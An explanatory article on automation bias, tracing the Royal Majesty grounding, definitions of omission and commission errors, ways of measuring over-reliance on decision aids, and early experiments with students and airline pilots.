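# Automation bias: why people defer to automated outputs, and whether the same happens with generated images in design

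## What is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of searching for information and weighing it oneself. It leads people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Psychologists who worked with airline pilots named the tendency in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it among doctors, officials, soldiers and chatbot users. The question now is whether it also affects designers who start their work from AI-generated images.

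### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. The officers on the bridge thought the ship was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lane to Boston. No one was killed or injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

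The day before, about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver fell back on dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from compass heading and speed, with no correction for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions because its makers had not programmed it to detect the change. The radar map on the console still showed the ship on its planned line while wind and sea pushed it west.

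The officers had other ways to find out where they were. The ship also carried an independent Loran-C radio-navigation receiver, which gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The captain required the officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots could not reveal a GPS error.

That evening the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the entrance buoy of the Boston lanes. Sun glare kept him from seeing the buoy, and because the display showed the ship on course, he saw no need to confirm it. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy in the lane, but he told the captain that he had because, as he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then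 blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but took no action. According to the NTSB, the crew had missed the error for more than 34 hours. Its investigators concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

### The definition

To explain the officers' behaviour, the NTSB cited research by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists studying cockpit automation with NASA. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Most later work starts from this phrase.

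A cue is anything the system presents, such as a warning, a reading, a suggested diagnosis, or a ship's symbol on a map. The absence of a warning is also a cue to someone who has learned to expect one when things go wrong. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort and usually gives a good answer. "Do what the machine recommends" is a sensible heuristic when the machine is nearly always right, but like other rules of thumb, it fails when people apply it to a case it does not fit.

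The most important word in the definition is "replacement". An officer who compares the GPS position with the Loran-C and then decides to believe the GPS has used the automated cue as one piece of evidence. If he reads only the GPS, he has used the cue in place of the other evidence.

Seeking information and processing it can also fail separately. The chief officer never confirmed the buoy by eye. The second officer hardly had to seek information, since the lookouts brought it to him, but he did not take it into account. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which some people looked at everything they needed to expose a wrong recommendation and still followed it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Telling people to check more will not help much if they fail to process what they find.

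Authors differ on whether the term covers the errors or the habit behind them. Mosier and colleagues use it for the errors, while Lyell and colleagues define it as the tendency to use the cues in this way. Policy writers often define it more loosely. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) call it a tendency to "over-rely on an automated system". It makes more sense to use the term for the tendency and treat the errors as evidence of it, because a crew that never checks a GPS that never fails makes no errors but has the same habit that put the Royal Majesty aground. However, experimenters can only count errors, so they can detect the habit only when the machine is wrong.

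### Decision aids and the two errors

Most of the research concerns decision aids (also called decision support), systems that give a person alerts, diagnoses or recommendations and leave the decision to that person. The Royal Majesty's autopilot went further, since it steered the ship. But the map display and alarms were decision aids for the officer, whose job was to decide whether to step in.

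In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

Doctors can make both kinds of error with prescribing software. A doctor makes an omission error if he prescribes a drug that interacts dangerously with one the patient already takes, and doesn't notice because the software has no rule for that pair and shows no alert. He makes a commission error if the software warns against a drug that is safe for the patient and he cancels it without opening the drug reference, a click away, which would have shown that the alert was wrong. The patient then goes without a medicine he needs. Lyell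 and colleagues had medical students work through both situations in a simulated prescribing system.

The names can mislead, because the doctor's commission error consists of not prescribing something. An error is one of commission if the person followed a wrong signal, and one of omission if he missed a problem for which there was no signal, regardless of whether he then acted.

Omission errors also need to be compared with unaided performance, because only the extra misses count as automation bias. Doctors overlooked bad drug combinations before there was software to catch them, and they would have overlooked some of today's without it. Lyell and colleagues therefore included cases with no alerts, and Skitka gave the same monitoring task to students with and without an aid. Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce.

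### Complacency, trust, anchoring and biased algorithms

The literature on automation bias also covers several related ideas, sometimes under the same name. The closest is complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its known failure rate warrants. It usually concerns a process that runs by itself while somebody monitors it. The maker of the Royal Majesty's autopilot had warned in the manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing "a faultlessly functioning system".

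Automation bias concerns how a person reaches a decision, while complacency concerns where their attention goes. A complacent officer may stop looking at the instruments for weeks without making any decision, and a doctor who reads the drug reference carefully but still obeys a false alert shows automation bias without complacency. In practice the two often occur together, because a person who never looks at the other instruments can base decisions only on the machine's output. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

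In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. A nurse with six patients waiting may doubt a monitor but go along with it because she has no time to do otherwise. A pilot may trust an instrument completely and still cross-check it because the procedure requires it. The students in Skitka's experiment thought their aid was less reliable than it was, yet many still followed it into error. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do.

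Anchoring is the tendency for a first number or suggestion, even an arbitrary one, to pull later judgements towards it, whatever its source. If a doctor reads a computer's suggested dose and then chooses one close to it, the reason may be that the suggestion came from a computer or that it came first. To separate the two, an experimenter has to give the same wrong suggestion under different labels, or show automated and ordinary information together with equal prominence, as Skitka did in a later series of written scenarios. Many studies of automation bias have no such control, so some of what they report could be anchoring.

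Automation bias is different from algorithmic bias, which is a skew in a program's outputs. A diagnostic program that misses a disease more often in women than in men is skewed whether or not anyone reads its outputs. Automation bias lies in how people use the outputs, and it can do harm even when the program's mistakes fall evenly on everyone. The two biases compound each other when a doctor defers to the skewed program and passes its errors on to patients, since checking might have caught some of them.

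### Misuse and disuse, compliance and reliance

People can also rely on automation too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley proposed the terms "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for neglect of it. Misuse can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. As an example of disuse, Lee and See describe paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues note that research has often found both misuse and disuse.

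Omission and commission errors are both forms of misuse. For single pieces of advice, researchers tend to call it over-reliance when a person accepts wrong advice and under-reliance when a person rejects right advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Some people show algorithm aversion, which means they reject a machine's advice even though they would have taken it from a person or it would have improved their decision. Any remedy for automation bias has to take this aversion into account, because a doctor who learns to ignore every alert will stop making commission errors but will miss many real dangers.

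Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, drew a finer distinction in the early 2000s for alarms and warnings. Compliance, in Meyer's usage, is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance is holding off while it is silent. (This is narrower than the everyday sense of "reliance", which covers any use of a machine's output.) Neither is a fault in itself, and a good alarm deserves plenty of both. They respond to different experiences, however. False alarms mainly wear down compliance, as with a car alarm that nobody looks up for any more, while missed dangers mainly wear down reliance. Too much compliance produces commission errors and too much reliance produces omission errors. For the prescribing software, the possible outcomes are these:

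| The software | The doctor goes along with it | The doctor goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, real danger | Correct | Under-reliance |
| Alert, safe drug | Commission error (too much compliance) | Correct |
| No alert, real danger | Omission error (too much reliance) | Correct |
| No alert, safe drug | Correct | Needless change |

Reliance in Meyer's sense contributed heavily to the grounding of the Royal Majesty. The autopilot had an alarm that sounded whenever the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. The crew had heard it before, during short spells of bad reception, and the NTSB thought they probably took its silence to mean that the GPS was working properly. But once the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost perfectly and the alarm could not go off.

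The NTSB called this "primary/backup inversion", a term it took from the researchers Wiener and Curry. The crew had come to treat the alarm as the primary sign of trouble and the letters on the receiver's screen as the backup, the reverse of their actual roles. The depth alarm was also silent, because somebody had left it at zero, the harbour setting. At 3 metres, the usual setting at sea, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the ship struck.

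### An argument over the name

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machinery, objected that terms like "complacency" blame the operator before anyone has shown that the operator was at fault. Nobody can watch many instruments at once, and even an operator who divides attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails. A missed signal therefore does not prove that the operator was checking too little. "Bias" is open to the same objection, since it suggests poor judgement when the operator may have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

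The NTSB's findings partly support this objection. Its statement of probable cause begins with the officers' over-reliance, but also lists the cruise line's failure to train them and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system. The second officer had learned the equipment in three weeks on the job. The installer never connected the GPS receiver to a loud external alarm, although the receiver had a switch for one. The receiver's manufacturer marked dead-reckoned positions as invalid in the data stream, but the autopilot was not programmed to read the mark. The autopilot's manufacturer had expected a failed receiver to send blank fields or a frozen position. *On Your Watch*, a paper on ship automation that re-examines the same voyage, argues that computerisation seems to have opened new pathways to breakdown, and proposes automated systems that work better as members of a team.

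The objection is stronger for the first day of the voyage than for the last two hours. On the first day the officers had a receiver that had worked well for years, an alarm that could not sound, and a warning in small letters in another room. It is hard to see much bias in that, although the NTSB held that ordinary seamanship calls for a second source of position however reliable the first has been. By the last two hours, a buoy was missing and the lookouts were reporting lights that should not have been there. To check the ship's position, the second officer only had to switch the radar's range from 6 miles to 12, which would have brought Nantucket onto the screen.

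## How can deference be told apart from reasonable reliance?

The officers of the Royal Majesty followed the GPS throughout the voyage, so their behaviour alone does not show when reasonable reliance turned into deference. Researchers need to know what a person would have done without a machine, and how hard its output would have been to check, before they can say that the person relied on it too heavily.

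### Errors, switches and rejections

The simplest measure is the error rate on trials where the aid fails. Experimenters count commission errors by planting wrong recommendations among right ones and seeing how many people follow the wrong ones. They count omission errors by planting problems that the aid does not flag and seeing how many people miss them. In both cases, they must subtract the errors people make without the aid.

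Another measure compares the answer a person gives alone with the answer they give after seeing the advice. Medical researchers call it a negative consultation when wrong advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. Such a change is more direct evidence of harm, because the person's own right answer is on record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 of them used this before-and-after procedure.

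Both measures cover only the aid's failures, so someone who rejects all its advice gets a perfect score. To capture under-reliance as well as over-reliance, researchers sort decisions four ways, by whether the advice was right or wrong and whether the person accepted or rejected it. Reporting results for right and wrong advice separately is useful because changes in the two can cancel out. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants who saw predicted outcomes next to an AI's recommendations seemed to override fewer of the wrong ones but also followed more of the right ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

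If a doctor and a program both diagnose flu, the doctor may have followed the program or may simply have agreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of right first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right. Ideally both would be 100%. Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used these measures. Another ten used an older scheme, which counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person was already wrong before seeing the advice.

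### The choice of denominator

A single experiment can yield very different rates of automation bias. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 pictures of eardrums. For each picture, the participants chose between a normal eardrum and two kinds of middle-ear disease. They then saw the same pictures in a new order, each with a diagnosis that appeared to come from an AI but that the researchers had made up. Of these diagnoses, 18 were right and 3 were wrong.

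That gave 5,439 pairs of answers. In 174 of them, a participant went from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. The published counts allow at least five rates:

| What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 174 switches from right to wrong after wrong advice | all 5,439 pairs | 3% |
| The same 174 | 3,454 pairs with a right first answer | 5% |
| The same 174 | 777 pairs with wrong advice | 22% |
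| The same 174 | 322 pairs with wrong advice and a right first answer | 54% |
| 585 wrong final answers after wrong advice | 777 pairs with wrong advice | 75% |

The 3% is useful to a clinic that wants to know how often such a program would turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. It is a poor measure of how easily doctors defer, because it depends on how often the program is wrong. With one wrong diagnosis in the set instead of three, it would have been around 1%, even if the doctors were just as suggestible. The 54% is a better measure of deference because it covers only people who were right before they saw the advice. The 75% is the least informative, because 411 of those 585 answers were already wrong before the participants saw any advice.

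Published figures often differ in this way. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report an automation bias rate of 7% among 28 pathology staff who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. That is 38 negative consultations out of all 560 aided estimates, so it is comparable to the 3% for the eardrums, not the 54%. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered quiz questions with AI help, the AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases in which they were right at first, which is comparable to the 5%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides by all disagreements in which the AI was wrong, which can include cases where the person was wrong too. Hedman and colleagues themselves give "automation bias" as 1.2, which matches the ratio of the 174 right answers that people gave up to the 148 that they kept.

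Whether the AI appears to help also depends on how a right answer is defined. Rosbach's team counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for a genetic test. By that standard, the AI did slightly more harm than good, with 38 switches for the worse and 29 for the better. But people's estimates were closer to the true percentages on average when they had the AI. Counting switches leaves out large improvements such as a pathologist moving from 60% to a true value of 40%, because both are above the threshold.

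### Three baselines

Even with the same denominator, the size of the effect depends on the comparison. The most natural comparison is with no aid. On the three eardrum pictures with wrong advice, participants were right 41% of the time alone and 25% of the time with the advice, a fall of 16 percentage points. When different people work with and without the aid, there are no first answers from the aided group, so researchers have to infer how many people switched. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats the share of the unaided group who disagreed with the AI on a case as the most that could switch, then measures how far the aided group's average decision moved.

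A second baseline is performance with correct advice, which one trial with physicians gave its control group. This comparison usually produces a bigger effect because it includes both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of help from right advice. Hedman and colleagues report 83% accuracy on pictures with right advice (their table of individual decisions implies 78%) and 25% on pictures with wrong advice, a gap of 58 points. Harm from wrong advice accounts for only 16 of these points. Help from right advice accounts for another 16, since participants scored 67% alone on the pictures where the AI was right. The remaining 26 arise because the three pictures with wrong advice were harder. Experimenters can remove this difference in difficulty by giving right and wrong advice on the same cases, but the comparison still combines harm with lost help. This is enough for a hospital choosing between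 a good program and a worse one, but it cannot show whether the worse one is better than no program.

The third baseline is the person's own earlier answer. It reveals switches that a comparison of averages hides, but it can overstate the effect of advice, because people also change their minds for other reasons. In 44 cases, participants went from a wrong diagnosis to the right one although the advice was wrong, so the advice cannot have suggested the change. Some of the 174 harmful switches would probably also have happened without the advice. Estimating how many requires a group that answers twice with no advice in between. The pathologists waited two weeks before their second round so that they would be less likely to remember their first estimates, but their judgement could also drift in that time.

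Another worry is that people who have committed to an answer will defend it, and so defer less than they would in ordinary work. An experiment by Fogliato and colleagues compared people who predicted a defendant's risk of re-arrest before seeing an AI's recommendation with people who saw the recommendation from the start. It found no clear difference in accuracy, but Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) and doubt that the two conditions were really alike.

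### A worked example

Suppose an aid is right in 90% of cases and a person working alone is right in 80%. The person looks at each recommendation and decides whether to accept it. If each case has one right answer, accuracy with the aid is

p·a + (1 − p)·r·s

where p is the aid's accuracy, a is the share of right advice the person accepts, r is the share of wrong advice the person rejects, and s is the chance of then finding the right answer. The first term covers right advice that the person accepts. The second covers wrong advice that the person rejects and replaces with something better. Right advice that the person rejects adds nothing, and neither does wrong advice that the person accepts.

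Say the person accepts 95% of the right advice, rejects half of the wrong advice, and then finds the right answer 80% of the time. In 1,000 cases this gives:

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (900) | 855, all correct | 45, all wrong |
| Advice wrong (100) | 50, all wrong | 50, of which 40 correct |

The total is 895 correct answers, or 89.5%. This is much better than the person alone, but slightly worse than the 90% from accepting every output. The person's checking corrected 40 errors but introduced 45 new ones.

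Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. They call the score from simply passing on the AI's output the "AI floor". Small changes in how well people pick out the errors determine whether they score above or below this floor. If the person accepted 99% of the right advice and still caught half of the wrong advice, accuracy would rise to 93.1%. If they accepted only 85% of the right advice and rejected 80% of the wrong, it would drop to 82.9%.

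The value of s is probably too high as well. It assumes the person does as well on the cases the aid gets wrong as on any others. Machines and people often find the same cases hard, as happened with the three eardrum pictures. With s at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the total falls to 88%.

An experimenter who looked only at wrong advice would find that this person follows half of it, and might recommend more scepticism. Another, who saw that the person does worse than the aid alone, might recommend more trust. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to such contradictions, and propose splitting the loss in two. Reliance loss comes from following the aid too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. The person in the example rejects 95 of 1,000 recommendations, close to the number that are wrong, but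 almost half of the rejected recommendations are good.

They first calculate the score a perfectly rational person could get by choosing, case by case, between the human's first answer and the AI's. They then calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. Reliance loss is the difference between these two scores, and discrimination loss is the difference between the second score and the participants' actual score. They applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person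 would have gained little by overruling it.

### When does checking pay?

The person in the example decides by looking at the recommendation. Usually there is also the option of checking it against something else, at a price. If someone accepts an output unchecked, the expected loss is (1 − p)·L, where L is what an error costs. A check that catches an error with probability d reduces this to (1 − p)·(1 − d)·L but adds the cost of the check, c. Checking therefore pays when

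(1 − p)·d·L > c

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives this rule for readers deciding whether to trust or verify a scientific paper, first for a perfect check and then for one that can miss errors. If an aid is right 90% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and an error costs $1,000, the check is worth up to $80. If the aid is right 99% of the time, the check is worth only up to $8. So people should check a more reliable machine less, and a drop in checking as a machine improves is not in itself a sign of complacency.

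Checking takes attention as well as time. In Kuhle's model, attention is scarce and becomes more valuable as AI makes papers easier to write and the same number of readers has more of them to read. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using even if somebody checks everything, provided that checking takes much less effort than doing the task, as in copying figures out of documents. The tool isn't worth using where checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision.

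The rule assumes that a check never does damage, but people can replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models AI agents whose majority answer a verifier can replace. In that model, the benefit of a check is the error rate before it minus the verifier's own error rate. If a program is wrong 1% of the time and the person who overrules it is wrong 2% of the time, the check increases the error rate. The rule also assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss, but the person in the worked example still got a fifth of the caught cases wrong.

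A check is also worthless if it fails whenever the aid fails. The Royal Majesty's crew plotted the ship's position every hour, but they relied on the GPS to do it, so the plots took effort each time and could not reveal a GPS error.

The value of p is also a problem because it is an average, and people rarely face an average case. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail on snow. Experienced photographers leave it on most of the time and override it for snowy scenes. Someone who never checks can't learn which cases are likely to fail, or notice that p has fallen. Finally, the rule assumes that the person who decides whether to check also bears the loss from an error. For example, a nurse who skips a check saves her own time, but the patient bears the risk.

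### Is deference irrational?

Fok and Weld question whether a wrong outcome shows anything about the decision behind it. They imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who accepted both recommendations relied appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second, though the officer had no way to tell the two apart. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which accepting advice is appropriate if the AI can be expected to do better than the person. By this standard, an unsure person who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the AI turns out to be wrong.

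Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that it can even be rational to defer to an AI that is less accurate than oneself. In their model, a right decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working out the answer alone takes effort worth λ. A rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/(γ + β)

where P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the human are right. With a reward of 10, a penalty of 10 and an effort cost of 1, the last term is 5 percentage points. Someone who is right 80% of the time should then defer to an AI that is right 76% of the time, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the work. Holstein and colleagues still call this over-reliance, but they blame the incentives and not the person. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also treats engagement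 with a task as a matter of costs and benefits, borrowing the idea from behavioural economics.

These arguments rule out a common inference from experiments, that everyone who follows a highly accurate aid when it fails is biased. However, some of the arguments' predictions look doubtful. In the model, higher stakes shrink the last term, so people should defer less as more depends on the answer. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that participants with more at stake were, if anything, more likely to give in to an AI that was wrong. This was a trend in one experiment, so it is weak evidence. It could also fit the model if pressure made people doubt their own ability, which would lower their estimate of P(H).

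Errors are harder to explain as reasonable reliance when checking takes almost no effort. Skitka's students followed a wrong aid although they could read their gauges at a glance and had been told that the gauges were always right. With c close to zero and d close to one, they should check every time under the rule. The "looking but not seeing" experiments are also hard to explain as saving effort, since the participants had already looked at the information that exposed the error. A defender can reply that thinking about what one has seen also takes effort. That may be true, but if any failure to think is treated as saving effort, every error can be called reasonable and no experiment could count against the theory.

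Philosophers have a similar dispute. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that even when an AI is more accurate than human experts, its output should be one reason among others and should not pre-empt a person's judgement. Mosier and colleagues drew a similar distinction with the word "replacement". The distinction makes little practical difference in the example with the 99.999% AI, because a hunch that is right 60% of the time will almost never change the decision. It matters when the other evidence is strong and already available, as it was when the second officer's lookouts reported blue and white water ahead.

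## What did the first experiments with pilots and students find?

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which participants had a decision aid that sometimes failed and instruments that never did, and knew which was which. They had no reason to doubt the instruments, whereas an officer has some reason to doubt lookouts, who can be mistaken. Skitka describes the experiment in full in her report to NASA.

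### The simulated flight

The participants were 80 undergraduates, half of whom had the aid. They all flew a simplified aircraft on a computer screen with four parts. In the first, they used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol lined up with a drifting circle, a task that ran the whole time and took most of their attention. In the second, a pink square moved slowly across a map, and whenever it reached a red or blue triangle they had to press the matching button, as if radioing their position. The third showed gauges. If a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press its button, and if three did so at once, they had to press a reset button instead. The fourth showed messages from the aid, which reported these events and gave instructions for responding.

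The experiment included 100 events, spread over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. The aid gave a correct prompt for 88 of them. It gave no prompt for six, so anyone who waited for one would miss the event. For the other six, it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka warned the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways. At the end, everyone in the group still remembered that the other instruments were always accurate, so a misunderstanding of the instructions does not explain the results.

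Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Only one followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the aid helped overall. Aided students handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for the others. The averages break down like this:

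| Events | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.08 | 6.00 | −3.92 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The 6.00 follows from the totals, though Skitka does not state it. The unaided students had no wrong directives to follow, so they presumably got full marks for those events.

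The aided students would have scored about 95 if they had noticed the events the aid didn't announce as often as the unaided students did, and had ignored every wrong directive. Deference therefore cancelled more than half of what they gained from the aid. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so they did hardly better than they would have by always obeying it.

The 3% for unaided students measures whether they noticed events, not whether they responded correctly. On the six unannounced events, Skitka counted any response as noticing, even a press of the wrong button. On the 88 ordinary events, she counted only correct responses, and the unaided students failed 18% of the time. They may have noticed nearly everything but pressed the wrong button fairly often. The comparison with 41% is still fair because she scored both groups the same way.

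### Two slips in the report

In her discussion, Skitka reports that the aided students were 65% accurate on the six unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44, which makes their accuracy 59%. Students followed 65% of the wrong directives, so she probably put that figure in the wrong sentence. Aviation Today, a trade publication that covered the 1999 paper, reports that students missed 41% of the events and followed 65% of the wrong directives, which fits the averages.

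The other slip is Skitka's statement that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. Her table of correlations shows the opposite. The more often students thought the aid had given a wrong directive, the fewer wrong directives they had followed, with a correlation of −0.44. This resolves what she calls a "somewhat contradictory" overall picture, because the table also links more errors to the belief that following the aid made one's responses more accurate.

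It is still poor evidence that distrust protects people. The students filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so anyone who had caught the aid's mistakes would report more of them. On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so few of them can have thought it infallible.

### Were the students just dividing their attention?

Moray's point about divided attention does not explain the extra misses here, because the unaided students used the same joystick, map and gauges and noticed almost every event.

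There is no sign that the aided students left the gauges to the aid so that they could concentrate on the joystick task, which would be a better defence of their behaviour. They did not track the circle significantly better than the others. They also rated the experiment as equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard, though they may have saved some effort that the questionnaire did not pick up.

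The commission errors are harder to interpret because there is no unaided group to compare them with. The students might have followed a wrong message from any source, a possibility that Skitka took up later in her written scenarios. But the behaviour recurred in her next experiment, where students followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong directives. Having a second person help with the monitoring made no difference.

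### Pilots and a false fire warning

The students had practised for only ten minutes, so they might have deferred because they were inexperienced. But airline pilots spend years learning to check one instrument against another. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues published a study of pilots who normally flew "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The flights gave them opportunities for both omission and commission errors.

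During the flight, the system that shows engine readings and crew alerts displayed a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots during preparation that there were five other indicators of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

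Acting first and checking later may make sense, since an engine fire can destroy an aircraft, whereas an airliner can normally keep flying after losing one engine. But the pilots' own answers count against this defence of what they did. They may have been giving the textbook answer, which is easier with no alarm on the screen, but they did know it. A reminder of the procedure would probably not have helped much, since they had already had one.

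The fire warning result has the same weakness as the students' commission errors, because there was no group of pilots without the automated message. Aviation Today mentions a study by other researchers that did compare equipment, in which 25% of the pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews with auto-sensing equipment.

When Mosier's pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but that never appeared. It is unclear when these false memories formed. A pilot might misread the instruments during the flight, or might fill in the missing signs afterwards to make sense of the decision. Either way, an investigator cannot rely on a pilot's word that he cross-checked.

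The researchers also tested whether accountability would make pilots more careful. Their demands for accountability made no significant difference to performance. However, the pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had reported the same link in parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots.

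This link may exist because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so it does not show that feeling accountable makes people check. The failure of the experimental demands fits this explanation, but the demands may instead have been too weak to change how accountable anyone felt.

### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

The students' aid gave instructions, while the pilots' fire message only indicated a supposed problem. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared these two kinds of aid directly in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. They had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. Wing and tailplane stalls require nearly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who confuses them can make the situation worse.

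Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the icing condition, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, the pilots using them did worse than those with no aid. The harm was greatest with the command display and in icing conditions that the pilots did not know well.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. With groups of only nine, the size of the difference is uncertain. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, explain that the pilots mostly went wrong by following a recommendation that conflicted with another cue they had, the feel of the aircraft.

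How a plane feels is vaguer evidence than a gauge that is always right, and a pilot who has never experienced tailplane icing may not know how it should feel. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, by McGuirl and Sarter, points out that operators also usually learn only how reliable a system is overall, which is little help in a particular case.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007 with military-style command and control decisions. According to Manzey and colleagues, the experiment compared an aid that supplied information with three others that gave increasing support for the decision itself. All the aids improved decisions when they were accurate. When the advice was inaccurate, people made worse decisions than they did without an aid, and the drop was largest when the aid recommended one specific option as the best.

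Manzey's team expected the same result but did not find it. In their experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, in which valves could leak or jam and sensors could fail. One group diagnosed and managed the faults unaided. A second had an aid that diagnosed each fault. The third group's aid also listed actions to take, and the fourth group's aid carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The aids improved performance and, unlike Skitka's, reduced the workload that students felt. But automation bias appeared at all three levels of automation.

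With only about 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Differences between the tasks may also explain the conflicting results. In the capsule, the right repair follows almost directly from the diagnosis, so a student who accepts a wrong diagnosis has little left to decide. But a pilot who is told there is ice on the tail still has to work out what to do with the controls, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as it should. If this is right, an aid that only gives information is safer mainly when the person still has to think about what to do.

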